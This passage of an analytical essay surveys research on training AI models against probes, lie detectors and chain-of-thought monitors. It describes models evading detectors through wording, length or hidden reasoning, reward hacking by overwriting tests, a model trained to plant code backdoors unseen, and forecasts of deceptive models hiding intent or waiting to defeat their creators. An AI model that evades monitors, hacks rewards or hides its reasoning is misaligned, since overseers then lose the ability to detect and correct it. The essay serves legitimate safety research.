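They trained models with two methods, DPO and GRPO. DPO trains the model on the prepared answers. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a second network trained on the labellers' choices supplies the reward. When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, GRPO produced models that lied in over 85% of their answers, mostly undetected. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, the GRPO model lied in 8% of its answers. DPO models lied in less than 25% of their answers when the detector was realistic.

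The labellers' values alone don't explain the lying. If the detector catches a share $t$ of lies, the average lie is worth

$$2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t,$$

which beats the truth's value of 1 only if $t$ is below one third. At 70% the average lie is worth −0.1, yet below about that level the models lied most of the time. They did better than average because they found the lies that the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave report that the detector relies partly on wording, and that careful phrasing can fool it. DPO gives a model much less chance to discover such phrasing, since it never tries out answers of its own.

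Reading activations from a frozen copy of the model limits evasion to the text but doesn't prevent it, since changes to the text were enough to evade detection. Goodfire's setting is easier in one respect, because its reward doesn't favour false claims over true ones, whereas Cundy and Gleave's labellers prefer lies that escape detection.

Some of the evasive models could still be caught. One was trained against a detector that caught only 57% of lies. Its lies scored just under the alarm threshold, but many scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught those lies, but with more false alarms.

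### Does an accurate probe make reward training safe?

The March 2026 post argues that training on an accurate probe's verdict mostly reinforces honesty. Suppose such a probe flags cheating in 16 of a model's first 32 attempts at a task. Nearly all of the other 16 are honest, so training mostly rewards honest attempts. The post adds that reinforcement learning amplifies differences that already exist among the attempts, and few of those differences come from the probe failing.

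That is true of the first round, but the balance can shift later. As an illustration, suppose that 16 of the 32 attempts are cheats and the probe misses 5% of them. On average 0.8 cheats escape, or 0.05 for each honest attempt. Caught cheats earn nothing, missed cheats always earn the full reward, and honest attempts earn it two-thirds of the time because the task is hard. If each kind of attempt grows in proportion to its average reward, which simplifies real training, every round favours missed cheats over honest attempts by a factor of 1.5. After $n$ rounds there are

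$$0.05 \times 1.5^{\,n}$$

missed cheats for each honest attempt. That is 0.25 after four rounds, 0.85 after seven and 1.28 after eight, so by then they outnumber the honest attempts.

Even if the probe missed only one cheat in a thousand, missed cheats would take the lead after 18 rounds instead of eight. The advantage of 1.5 matters more than the miss rate. If the model gets good enough to pass every time honestly, the advantage disappears and the ratio stops growing.

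The example also assumes that the probe keeps missing the same kind of cheat. If it missed one cheat in 20 by chance, no kind of cheat would work better than any other. Cheats would earn 0.05 on average, compared with 0.67 for an honest attempt, and cheating would die out. The argument for safety depends on whether the misses follow a pattern that the model can repeat.

Models trained against probes that read their activations have often evaded them by changing some feature of their responses. In Cundy and Gleave's case the feature was wording, and in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) it was length. Some early probes in the 2026 paper averaged the activations over a whole response or read only its last token (a word or piece of a word). Responses grew longer during training, and the model easily evaded these probes. The researchers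 switched to a probe that learns which parts of a response to weigh most, and its score was robust to length.

Keeping the model close to its starting point also helps. Cundy and Gleave subtract from the reward a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for departing from a reference model (the KL penalty). The best possible model under such a penalty has a known form,

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta},$$

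where $\pi_0$ is the reference model. Selection therefore has a ceiling. If a missed cheat earns 1 more than an honest attempt, the final ratio in the example is $0.05\,e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 0.37 for $\beta = 0.5$ and about 1,100 for $\beta = 0.1$. Real training doesn't reach this ideal, but Cundy and Gleave's results point the same way. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, lying fell towards zero as they raised $\beta$. Below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. At 0.001, they followed a fixed template that opened with a note about responding with caution and then cited "initial reports".

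Their more accurate detectors kept the model honest over a wider range of $\beta$, but they think this was because the network supplying the reward had seen too few undetected lies to learn that such lies earn a high reward. When they gave the model a more powerful reward network, it generally lied more. They expect larger models to need fewer examples to learn that undetected lies are rewarded.

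The March 2026 post cites a supporting experiment, apparently Wong, Engels and Nanda's *Steering RL Training*, on reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring to earn reward without doing the task. A related paper, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, describes a coding environment in which the small model Qwen3-4B can overwrite the tests that grade its programs. The post's author reports that including a reward-hacking probe in the reward was very effective at reducing hacking and only slightly reduced the probe's accuracy. *HACKTRACE* (2026) also reports little cheating under probe penalties, with 2.2% to 2.9% of passing solutions cheating over most of training in groups of runs that used two different probes.

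FAR.AI is also optimistic about ordinary reinforcement learning. Its article *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* argues that hiding from a probe is harder than fooling a monitor that reads only text, because suppressing representations that a model's other abilities depend on tends to hurt performance, and because normal training puts less pressure on activations than on outputs. FAR.AI says its later experiments, which used rewards that a program can verify, found surprisingly little optimisation against probes.

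These results are encouraging for the first phase of the illustration, but they would be more convincing if the cheating had been hard to see. In *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a forum post about a similar experiment, the probe had a nearly perfect AUC, but the hack just copied a value from the prompt, so a text search would have found it. Researchers choose visible misbehaviour because they need to know when the probe is wrong, whereas a developer would most want to train on a probe when nobody can check it this way.

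### Keeping the reward away from what the probe reads

*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) uses the human brain as an example. Byrnes argues that because people feel rewarded or distressed when they merely believe that a faraway friend is happy or suffering, some innate system must read the brain's learned beliefs and turn them into reward. That system would be a kind of interpretability tool inside the training loop.

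Byrnes thinks this works as well as it does because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately, updating beliefs when predictions fail and desires in response to reward. A reward based on reading the beliefs therefore changes what the person wants, but creates no gradient that would make the beliefs harder to read. Ordinary language models have no such separation, and Byrnes agrees that the straightforward version of this training is almost certainly a bad idea for them.

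On 13 February 2026 he added a correction. Suppose the belief part already contains two plans to deceive, only one of which sets off the alarm. Reward can't create the undetectable plan, but if the system tries it by chance, reward will make it more frequent. A plan that only partly avoids the alarm may also earn some reward, so the system could move step by step towards full evasion.

In the earlier illustration, Byrnes's design would stop training from directly producing new kinds of missed cheats, but it wouldn't stop the initial 0.05 from growing. He still considers it much less obviously doomed than the usual setup, because the reward can't directly alter most of what the system has learned.

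Nobody knows how to build this separation into a competitive language model. A commenter on his post suggested gradient routing, which limits which parameters a training signal can change. The probe's signal would then change only the parameters that hold desires. The commenter added that such parameters may not exist, and that training might still lead the model around the probe by a longer route.

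### Training a model to be easier to read

All of these methods push a probe's score in some direction. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, instead trains the model so that a probe can read certain facts correctly, whatever those facts are. Small linear classifiers, attached to one layer during training, try to predict things like which words occurred recently in the text. Their errors go into the loss:

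$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{heads}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual loss for predicting text. The right answers come from the text itself, so the model can't lower the second term by hiding the information.

Dingeto trained Pythia-160M, a very small language model, to keep 64 chosen words readable from its activations. Probes that had played no part in the training then detected those words with an AUC of 0.97–0.99, compared with 0.77–0.80 in an ordinary model. The loss on text rose by 0.010, though the true difference could be zero.

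New probes were essential. With 512 words, most of them rare, the classifiers attached during training reached a low loss by always answering "absent", and new probes could not read the words from the activations. Reweighting the loss so that rare words counted more fixed this, but raised the loss on text by 0.14–0.20. Training can therefore satisfy a signal designed to improve readability without improving readability, as it did in Ferreira and colleagues' runs with top-layer attention.

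Dingeto also tested training the tool that produces the explanation. A natural-language autoencoder has one network that describes an activation in words and another that rebuilds the activation from the description, and its designers treat good reconstruction as a sign of a good description. In an artificial setting where Dingeto knew the true content, the two networks developed a private code in all five standard training runs. For example, the first network might write "red" for something blue because the second had learned to read "red" as blue. With a separately trained reconstructor, false wording mostly stopped improving the reconstruction, while true statements still helped.

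Readings can also become inaccurate when nobody trains on them. When probes were fitted to a model that was still training, their accuracy fell nearly to chance within 1,500 further steps. The information was intact, and a simple linear adjustment that needed no labels restored the probes in all nine cases. This agrees with Wehner and Fritz's finding that retrained probes recover most of their accuracy. A drop in a probe's accuracy during training therefore isn't proof of evasion, since ordinary drift can also cause it.

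The readable content also eroded within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning once the extra classifiers were removed. The gain applied only to the chosen words, and on other words new probes did no better than they did in the ordinary model (0.66 against 0.70).

Dingeto says the method certifies what the model stores, not what it uses. Replacing the activations at the readable layer barely changed the model's behaviour, so a model could keep a fact fully readable there while basing its decisions on information held elsewhere.

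## Do the manipulation results tell us anything about more capable models?

The manipulation results provide very little evidence about whether the danger grows with capability, because none of the experimenters set out to compare weaker models with stronger ones. The results do show that training on an explanation can change the explanation alone, and they give some guidance on which tools a developer could still trust after such training.

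The argument from fooled heatmaps to advanced AI has five steps:

1. A model's predictions on the data do not determine its explanations.
2. Gradient descent on a loss that includes an explanation can reach models that keep their predictions but have different explanations.
3. Developers want to train on interpretability tools exactly where outputs cannot separate good models from bad ones.
4. Such training may therefore change what the tool reports and leave the model's reasoning as it was.
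5. This becomes more likely as models become more capable.

### From heatmaps to probes

The evidence for the first step is strong for heatmaps, since Anders and colleagues proved it for gradients. But a language model developer would more likely train on a probe, which takes activations as input.

Predictions don't fix a probe's reading either. Suppose one layer passes two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, to a next layer that computes $3h_1 + 5h_2$, and a probe watches $h_1$ because it is high when the model lies. Now let the first layer store the two numbers in swapped positions and let the next layer compute $5h_1 + 3h_2$. The result is the same for every input, but the probe now watches a number that has nothing to do with lying. In general, any invertible matrix $M$ allows the same trick, because

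$$(WM^{-1})(Mh) = Wh,$$

where $W$ holds the next layer's weights. In a transformer many layers share the same activations, so all of them would have to change to match.

The bank's redundant tax field worked only because some records never occur. The swap needs no such gap in the data, so no test on outputs could expose it. The swap is also much easier to undo, because anyone with a few labelled examples can train a new probe that will detect the lying signal in its new position. Wehner and Fritz's retrained probes recovered their accuracy in much this way. To defeat every new probe, a model would have to store the signal in a form that no simple classifier can read, and the swap doesn't show that this is practical.

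### What does it cost to change a reading?

Heo and colleagues trained networks to produce false heatmaps while keeping their accuracy nearly unchanged. This is direct evidence for the second step, because it shows that such models exist and that training can find them.

The manipulation results don't show how often a well-meaning developer would end up with a manipulated model. Heo and colleagues chose a target that no honest network would meet, and their loss also rewarded the network for keeping its answers the same. A penalty on a lie detector's score, by contrast, is equally low for a model that lies undetectably and a model that doesn't lie. Heo and colleagues also started with a fully trained network, whereas a developer could apply the signal before the model has learned anything worth hiding.

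A model trained on an interpretability signal can change its reading without changing its reasoning (evasion), or it can really stop doing what the developer dislikes (reform). Training will tend towards whichever loses less performance, though not reliably, because gradient descent follows the local slope and can miss a solution that loses less but is far away.

The fooling experiments measured only how hard evasion is. It was easy for most heatmaps and for attention weights on pronouns, and much harder for SmoothGrad. The experiments with honest penalties, which were meant to change what a model relies on, show that it also matters how hard the penalized feature is to give up. On Decoy MNIST, the network stopped using the grey squares, which were easy to give up. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiment on film reviews, the model evaded the penalty on top-layer attention, which it could do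 with no difficulty.

The manipulation results indicate how hard it is to change a model's explanations without changing its behaviour. Confidently predicting whether an interpretability signal would stay accurate under training also requires knowing how hard it is to change the behaviour itself, and nobody knows this for the behaviours that worry AI safety researchers most.

### Signals for cases where outputs agree

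Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, argues for trying to use model internals in training in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* (2026). He gives two examples of what a developer might learn only from a model's internals: whether it did something for the right reasons, and whether it behaved well only because it knew that someone was training or watching it. These examples also support the third step, since a model that is honest only under observation gives the same answers under observation as an honest model.

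Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the pessimistic version of this point in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He writes that nobody has a general method for putting particular inner properties into a system, or for verifying that they are there, because a loss function operates on observable behaviour.

Projected explanations resist manipulation because the model's answers on real data completely determine them, so they can't distinguish two models that give the same answers on that data. Any method that does distinguish them must depend on properties that those answers don't determine. These include properties that matter a great deal, such as how the model would behave if its input suggested that nobody was monitoring it, and irrelevant ones, such as which of two positions stores a number. Developers need a method that responds to the important properties and ignores the irrelevant ones, but the gradient maps that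 researchers manipulated responded to both.

Training on interpretability signals could still work, because a reading can be hard to change even if it isn't logically tied to the model's outputs. FAR.AI's optimism about probes depends on this. Ferreira and colleagues' penalty on attention rollout, unlike their penalty on top-layer attention, did change which words the model relied on.

### From "may" to "does"

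The first three steps imply that training may satisfy a signal by changing the reading. The best-known evidence that this sometimes happens in a large model comes from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer. This is only a related case, because a chain of thought is easier to read than activations.

OpenAI researchers (Baker and colleagues, 2025) trained a frontier reasoning model on coding tasks and penalised it when a monitor found signs of reward hacking in its chain of thought. Mowshowitz reports in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) that, at low levels of optimisation, the penalty produced a more capable agent that hacked no more than before. Later in training, the agent wrote harmless-looking reasoning and hacked anyway. Mowshowitz thinks models typically first learn to avoid getting caught by not cheating, which is the easier strategy to find,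 and learn to fool the monitor only with a lot more training.

The monitor's limited view weakens the case. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), a forum post that reviews the dispute, relays a comment by Josh Levy that the monitor could see the model's reasoning but not its code edits or tool calls. Baker and colleagues did this on purpose, to study pressure on the chain of thought in isolation. As a result, the model only had to keep the hack out of its reasoning and could still carry it out through its code edits and tool calls. A monitor that saw everything would have made evasion harder, perhaps harder than solving the task properly.

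The ordinary reward in that experiment encouraged the model to cheat. In Heo and colleagues' setup, nothing rewarded the network for continuing to use its old features, beyond the fact that they already worked. This is probably the most important difference between the two kinds of evidence, because training on a coding task with flawed tests keeps bringing the bad behaviour back.

Kaufmann and colleagues, whose abstract the same post quotes, built a framework around this difference. They split the reward into a part that depends on the final output and a part that depends on the chain of thought, and classified the two as aligned, orthogonal or in conflict before training. They then trained language models in environments of each type. When the parts were in conflict, the chain of thought became less useful for monitoring. They also found such rewards difficult to optimise, which fits Mowshowitz's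 view that evasion is harder to learn.

A developer could apply the same test to a probe. Penalizing a model when a probe detects rudeness is probably orthogonal to the task reward if rudeness earns nothing, but penalizing it when a probe detects cheating is in conflict with the task reward if cheating works.

### Does capability make it worse?

Extending these results to more capable models is the weakest step. Researchers ran the manipulation experiments on image classifiers, small networks for tabular data, and language models of BERT's generation. DenseNet121 resisted Active fooling almost completely, while two other networks did not. But these networks differ in architecture as well as size, and none is more capable than the others in the sense that matters here.

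The results give faint hints about the effect of size. Bareeva and colleagues' wide networks lost far less accuracy under manipulation than their narrow ones, and on film reviews Pruthi and colleagues' BERT lost far less than their BiLSTM, so more spare parameters seem to let a model evade with less loss of accuracy. But a classifier with more filters only has more room for two tasks at once, and it is not aware that anyone is inspecting it with a heatmap.

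Capability could matter for language models in at least two other ways. A more capable model might explore better during reinforcement learning and find the lies that a detector misses. Cundy and Gleave expect something similar of larger models. A sufficiently capable model might also know about the detector and plan around it, even without any training pressure. Evan Hubinger, in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, warns that a smart enough deceptive model can choose not to reveal its deception in its chain of thought, whether or not anyone has trained on it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, likewise expects in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that highly advanced models may eventually learn to hide their intentions. Both are forecasts that heatmap experiments could not confirm or refute.

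Greater capability could also have the opposite effect. In the earlier illustration of missed cheats, cheating stopped increasing once the model could pass every task honestly. On any fixed task, a stronger model loses less by giving up cheating. But developers move on to harder tasks, so this is only weakly reassuring.

The little evidence on deliberate evasion by language models is mildly reassuring. Anthropic's *Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning in current language models* is the nearest language-model counterpart to the fooling experiments, because the researchers wanted the evasion to succeed. According to the summary in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, they trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to plant subtle backdoors (hidden weaknesses) in code without alerting a monitor. When the monitor saw only the finished code, the model used its reasoning to design more sophisticated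 backdoors. When a monitor also read the reasoning, the model used it to argue that the backdoor was harmless. When the researchers trained against both monitors together, the model could not use its reasoning to improve its success rate without alerting the monitor that read it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* makes a related claim about current models. Newer models are far more capable than Sonnet 3.7, and neither result concerns activations.

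Yudkowsky considers an AI that bides its time until it is sure it can defeat its creators. If developers recreated a rough version of that situation in a toy setting and trained against it, he expects the result would be a set of incoherent local patches to the AI's thinking, which would almost certainly break in a superintelligence that thinks very different thoughts. On this view, even without evasion, a real reform confirmed by every held-out tool might not last. Heo, Piratla and colleagues' gradients of zero at every training example are a small-scale example of a patch that holds only where it was applied, but it would be a stretch to call them evidence about superintelligence.

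### The case for a ban

Yudkowsky's best-known sentence on this subject is "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In the sentence before it, he more carefully says that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly produces more aligned thoughts and partly produces unaligned ones that are harder to detect. The manipulation results support the second part, since they show that gradient descent can reach models of that kind. Yudkowsky doesn't estimate how large each part is, and the experiments don't measure it.

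Mowshowitz's rule is to train only on a model's final output, and never on the method that produced it or on what a technique for analysing that method reports, because the technique is how the developer finds out when the model is misbehaving. A developer who breaks the rule may get a better model for a while, but loses the means of detecting misbehaviour. This argument is stronger than "it won't work", since it holds even if training on the technique's reports succeeds more often than it fails. Steven Byrnes accepts the argument for ordinary language models. He allows one exception in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, for tools good enough to detect every problematic thought, but he considers such tools a long shot.

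The rule is harder to follow than it sounds. If a monitor detects a model exploiting a bug and the developer fixes the bug, the monitor's output has influenced training, and the remaining exploits are the ones the monitor missed. OpenAI's researchers raised this concern but had not yet seen any sign of it in their experiments. Mowshowitz counts all such uses as forbidden pressure. Under that strict reading, developers could not act on anything they discover, so monitoring would be of little use.

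*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that a model trained only against a monitor of its outputs can still produce reasoning text that hides bad behaviour. One cause is that learning to write safe-looking answers may lead the model to write safe-looking reasoning too. The other is that each word depends on the words before it, so safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking answer more likely and training reinforces both.

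John Wentworth, another AI safety writer, accepts that the argument applies more broadly. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, he objects even to training on human judgements of a model's outputs, because that rewards bad behaviour that looks good and makes the remaining problems harder to see. His position is at least consistent, since anyone who trains on outputs but refuses to train on internals needs a reason for treating the two differently.

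### Robust compared with what?

Nanda argues that all training optimises some stand-in for what developers want, and he sees no reason in principle to allow behaviour as a stand-in but forbid internals. He thinks whether training on internals is acceptable depends on facts that nobody has established yet.

Nanda also offers a criterion for how robust a term added to the loss must be, since adding one pushes gradient descent to find a way around it. If the only way to do well on the task is to break the term, the term has to be extremely robust. If a harmless alternative exists, the term only has to be harder to break than the alternative is to adopt, so a fairly weak tool can be enough. Nanda says this seems to work somewhat in CAFT, a method he helped develop. He expects the approach to work best for steering how a model generalises, for example by keeping a model that has learned one narrow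 bad habit from behaving badly in general.

By this standard, the manipulation results are a warning about particular tools. Readings of top-layer attention are so easy to break that even a weak incentive will break them. The results provide no evidence about tools that nobody has tried to fool.

Nanda worries most about developers who keep retraining the probe during training, say every 100 steps. The swap of $h_1$ and $h_2$ shows why this has both a benefit and a drawback. If the probe is frozen, the model can easily avoid detection by moving the signal to another position, where a new probe trained afterwards will probably find it. Regular retraining prevents this and so strengthens the training signal, but anything that still goes undetected will be something that simple probes can't read at all. Nanda expects that regular retraining would make the method more effective and also break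 more of the tools that developers would want later.

People who have thought about this for years disagree over whether it is more dangerous to train on gradients through a probe or on a reward computed from it. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* ranked gradients as worse. A commenter under Nanda's post guessed that rewards would do more damage to other tools, because a gradient through one probe will probably defeat only that probe, while a reward may teach the model to avoid a whole family of them. Another comment there points out that the reward models long used to train chatbots are roughly a probe on a network's last layer, and that nothing terrible seems to have happened to interpretability as a result. The comparison is loose, because a reward model is normally a separate network, like the frozen copy in Goodfire's experiment.

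### Keeping some tools out of training

If some training on internals is going to happen, the obvious safeguard is a held-out tool. Matt MacDermott worked out the basic argument in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025). Suppose that 90% of a developer's training ideas produce misaligned models. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a small change to the parameters is enough to get round it. If the developer adds the test to the loss, every model passes and still only about 10% are aligned. If the developer leaves the loss alone and discards any model that fails, the share of aligned models among those that pass is

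$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 50\%.$$

MacDermott compares two ways of searching for a French speaker. Someone who tests strangers on a phrase until one can translate it will probably find a French speaker. Bob instead puts up a poster offering a million pounds to the first person who can say a phrase in French, and the first passer-by looks it up with ChatGPT.

The assumption that the test is easy to get round does most of the work, and this is where the manipulation results are useful. For Grad-CAM or top-layer attention it is roughly true. For the grey squares in Decoy MNIST it was false, because training on the reading repaired the networks. So let $q$ be the share of failing misaligned models that training makes aligned, with the rest merely learning to pass. In MacDermott's example 81% of models are misaligned and fail, so training on the test leaves

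$$0.10 + 0.81\,q$$

of them aligned. MacDermott's scenario is $q = 0$, and training beats discarding once $q$ is above about 0.49. Heo and colleagues designed their experiments to give a $q$ of zero, so they can't be used to estimate it.

A second test, B, with the same accuracy and independent errors, gives the developer more options. The table extends the example on the assumption that training on the first test, A, has no effect on B. The last two columns show the number of training runs per model kept.

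| Use of the tests | Aligned, $q=0$ | Aligned, $q=0.5$ | Runs, $q=0$ | Runs, $q=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on A | 10% | 51% | 1 | 1 |
| Train on A and B | 10% | 55% | 1 | 1 |
| Discard on A | 50% | 50% | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Train on A, discard on B | 50% | 90% | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| Discard on A and B | 90% | 90% | 11 | 11 |

Training on both tests is a poor choice in either column. Holding both out is the safest option but needs about 11 full training runs, which no developer of a frontier model could afford. Training on one test and holding out the other does as well as holding both out, at a fifth of the cost, when training really repairs half of the failing models. If training repairs none, it does no better than discarding models that fail a single test. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, describes the same trade-off in general terms. Some proxies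 for alignment are more useful in training and others are more useful held out, and the held-out proxies determine how well the developer can measure alignment and how much it costs to try again.

All of this assumes that B's errors are independent of A's. If training on A with $q = 0$ also shifts B's reading, B might catch only 20% of the misaligned models instead of 90%. Discarding the models B flags would then leave a group in which only 11% are aligned, which is hardly better than using no test. Dimanov and colleagues fooled six explanation methods with a single penalty, and in Heo and colleagues' networks, manipulating one method's explanations often distorted another's. These transfer results are probably the most useful part of the manipulation literature for developers of more capable models. They show that two tools with different names can be nearly the same test, and that a developer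 can check for this by training on one and testing the other.

MacDermott concedes that real numbers may be far worse than his. If 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass a test, discarding the models that fail raises the aligned share to only about 2%. Getting past 50% would take seven independent tests of this kind.

In a comment on Nanda's post, quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, Bronson Schoen argues that internals are a special case because developers have nothing further to check. A developer who has trained on behaviour can check the chain of thought, and one who has trained on the chain of thought can check the internals. After training on the internals, an absence of bad readings may just mean that the problem is now hidden. Schoen also expects AI companies to adopt any such method that helps their products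 unless somebody has already proved that it causes hiding, which he thinks puts the burden of proof the wrong way round. Nanda replied that "internals" covers many techniques. If simple probes stop working, more complex probes may still work, and so may models trained to answer questions about activations.

Both are partly right. The tools Nanda lists do exist, but Dimanov and colleagues fooled six methods, several of which looked quite different from one another. Nanda also doubts that interpretability is ready to serve as the final check, since he knows of no lie detector that he trusts. That weakens the case for the ban, because there is less to lose, and equally weakens the case for training on some tools and relying on the rest.

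Some ways of using a reading put less pressure on it than a penalty does. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests that when a monitor catches misbehaviour, a language model should describe it in general terms, and the developer should then train on written principles against it and against versions that would be harder to catch. This resembles the finding that, in image classifiers, counterexamples in the training data fixed shortcuts more dependably than penalties on explanations did. Mowshowitz's strict view would still count the paper's approach as pressure. If models keep failing a held-out tool's checks, the developer learns only to stop. Yudkowsky objects that we could know a medium-strength system is planning to kill us and still not know how to build a stronger one that isn't.
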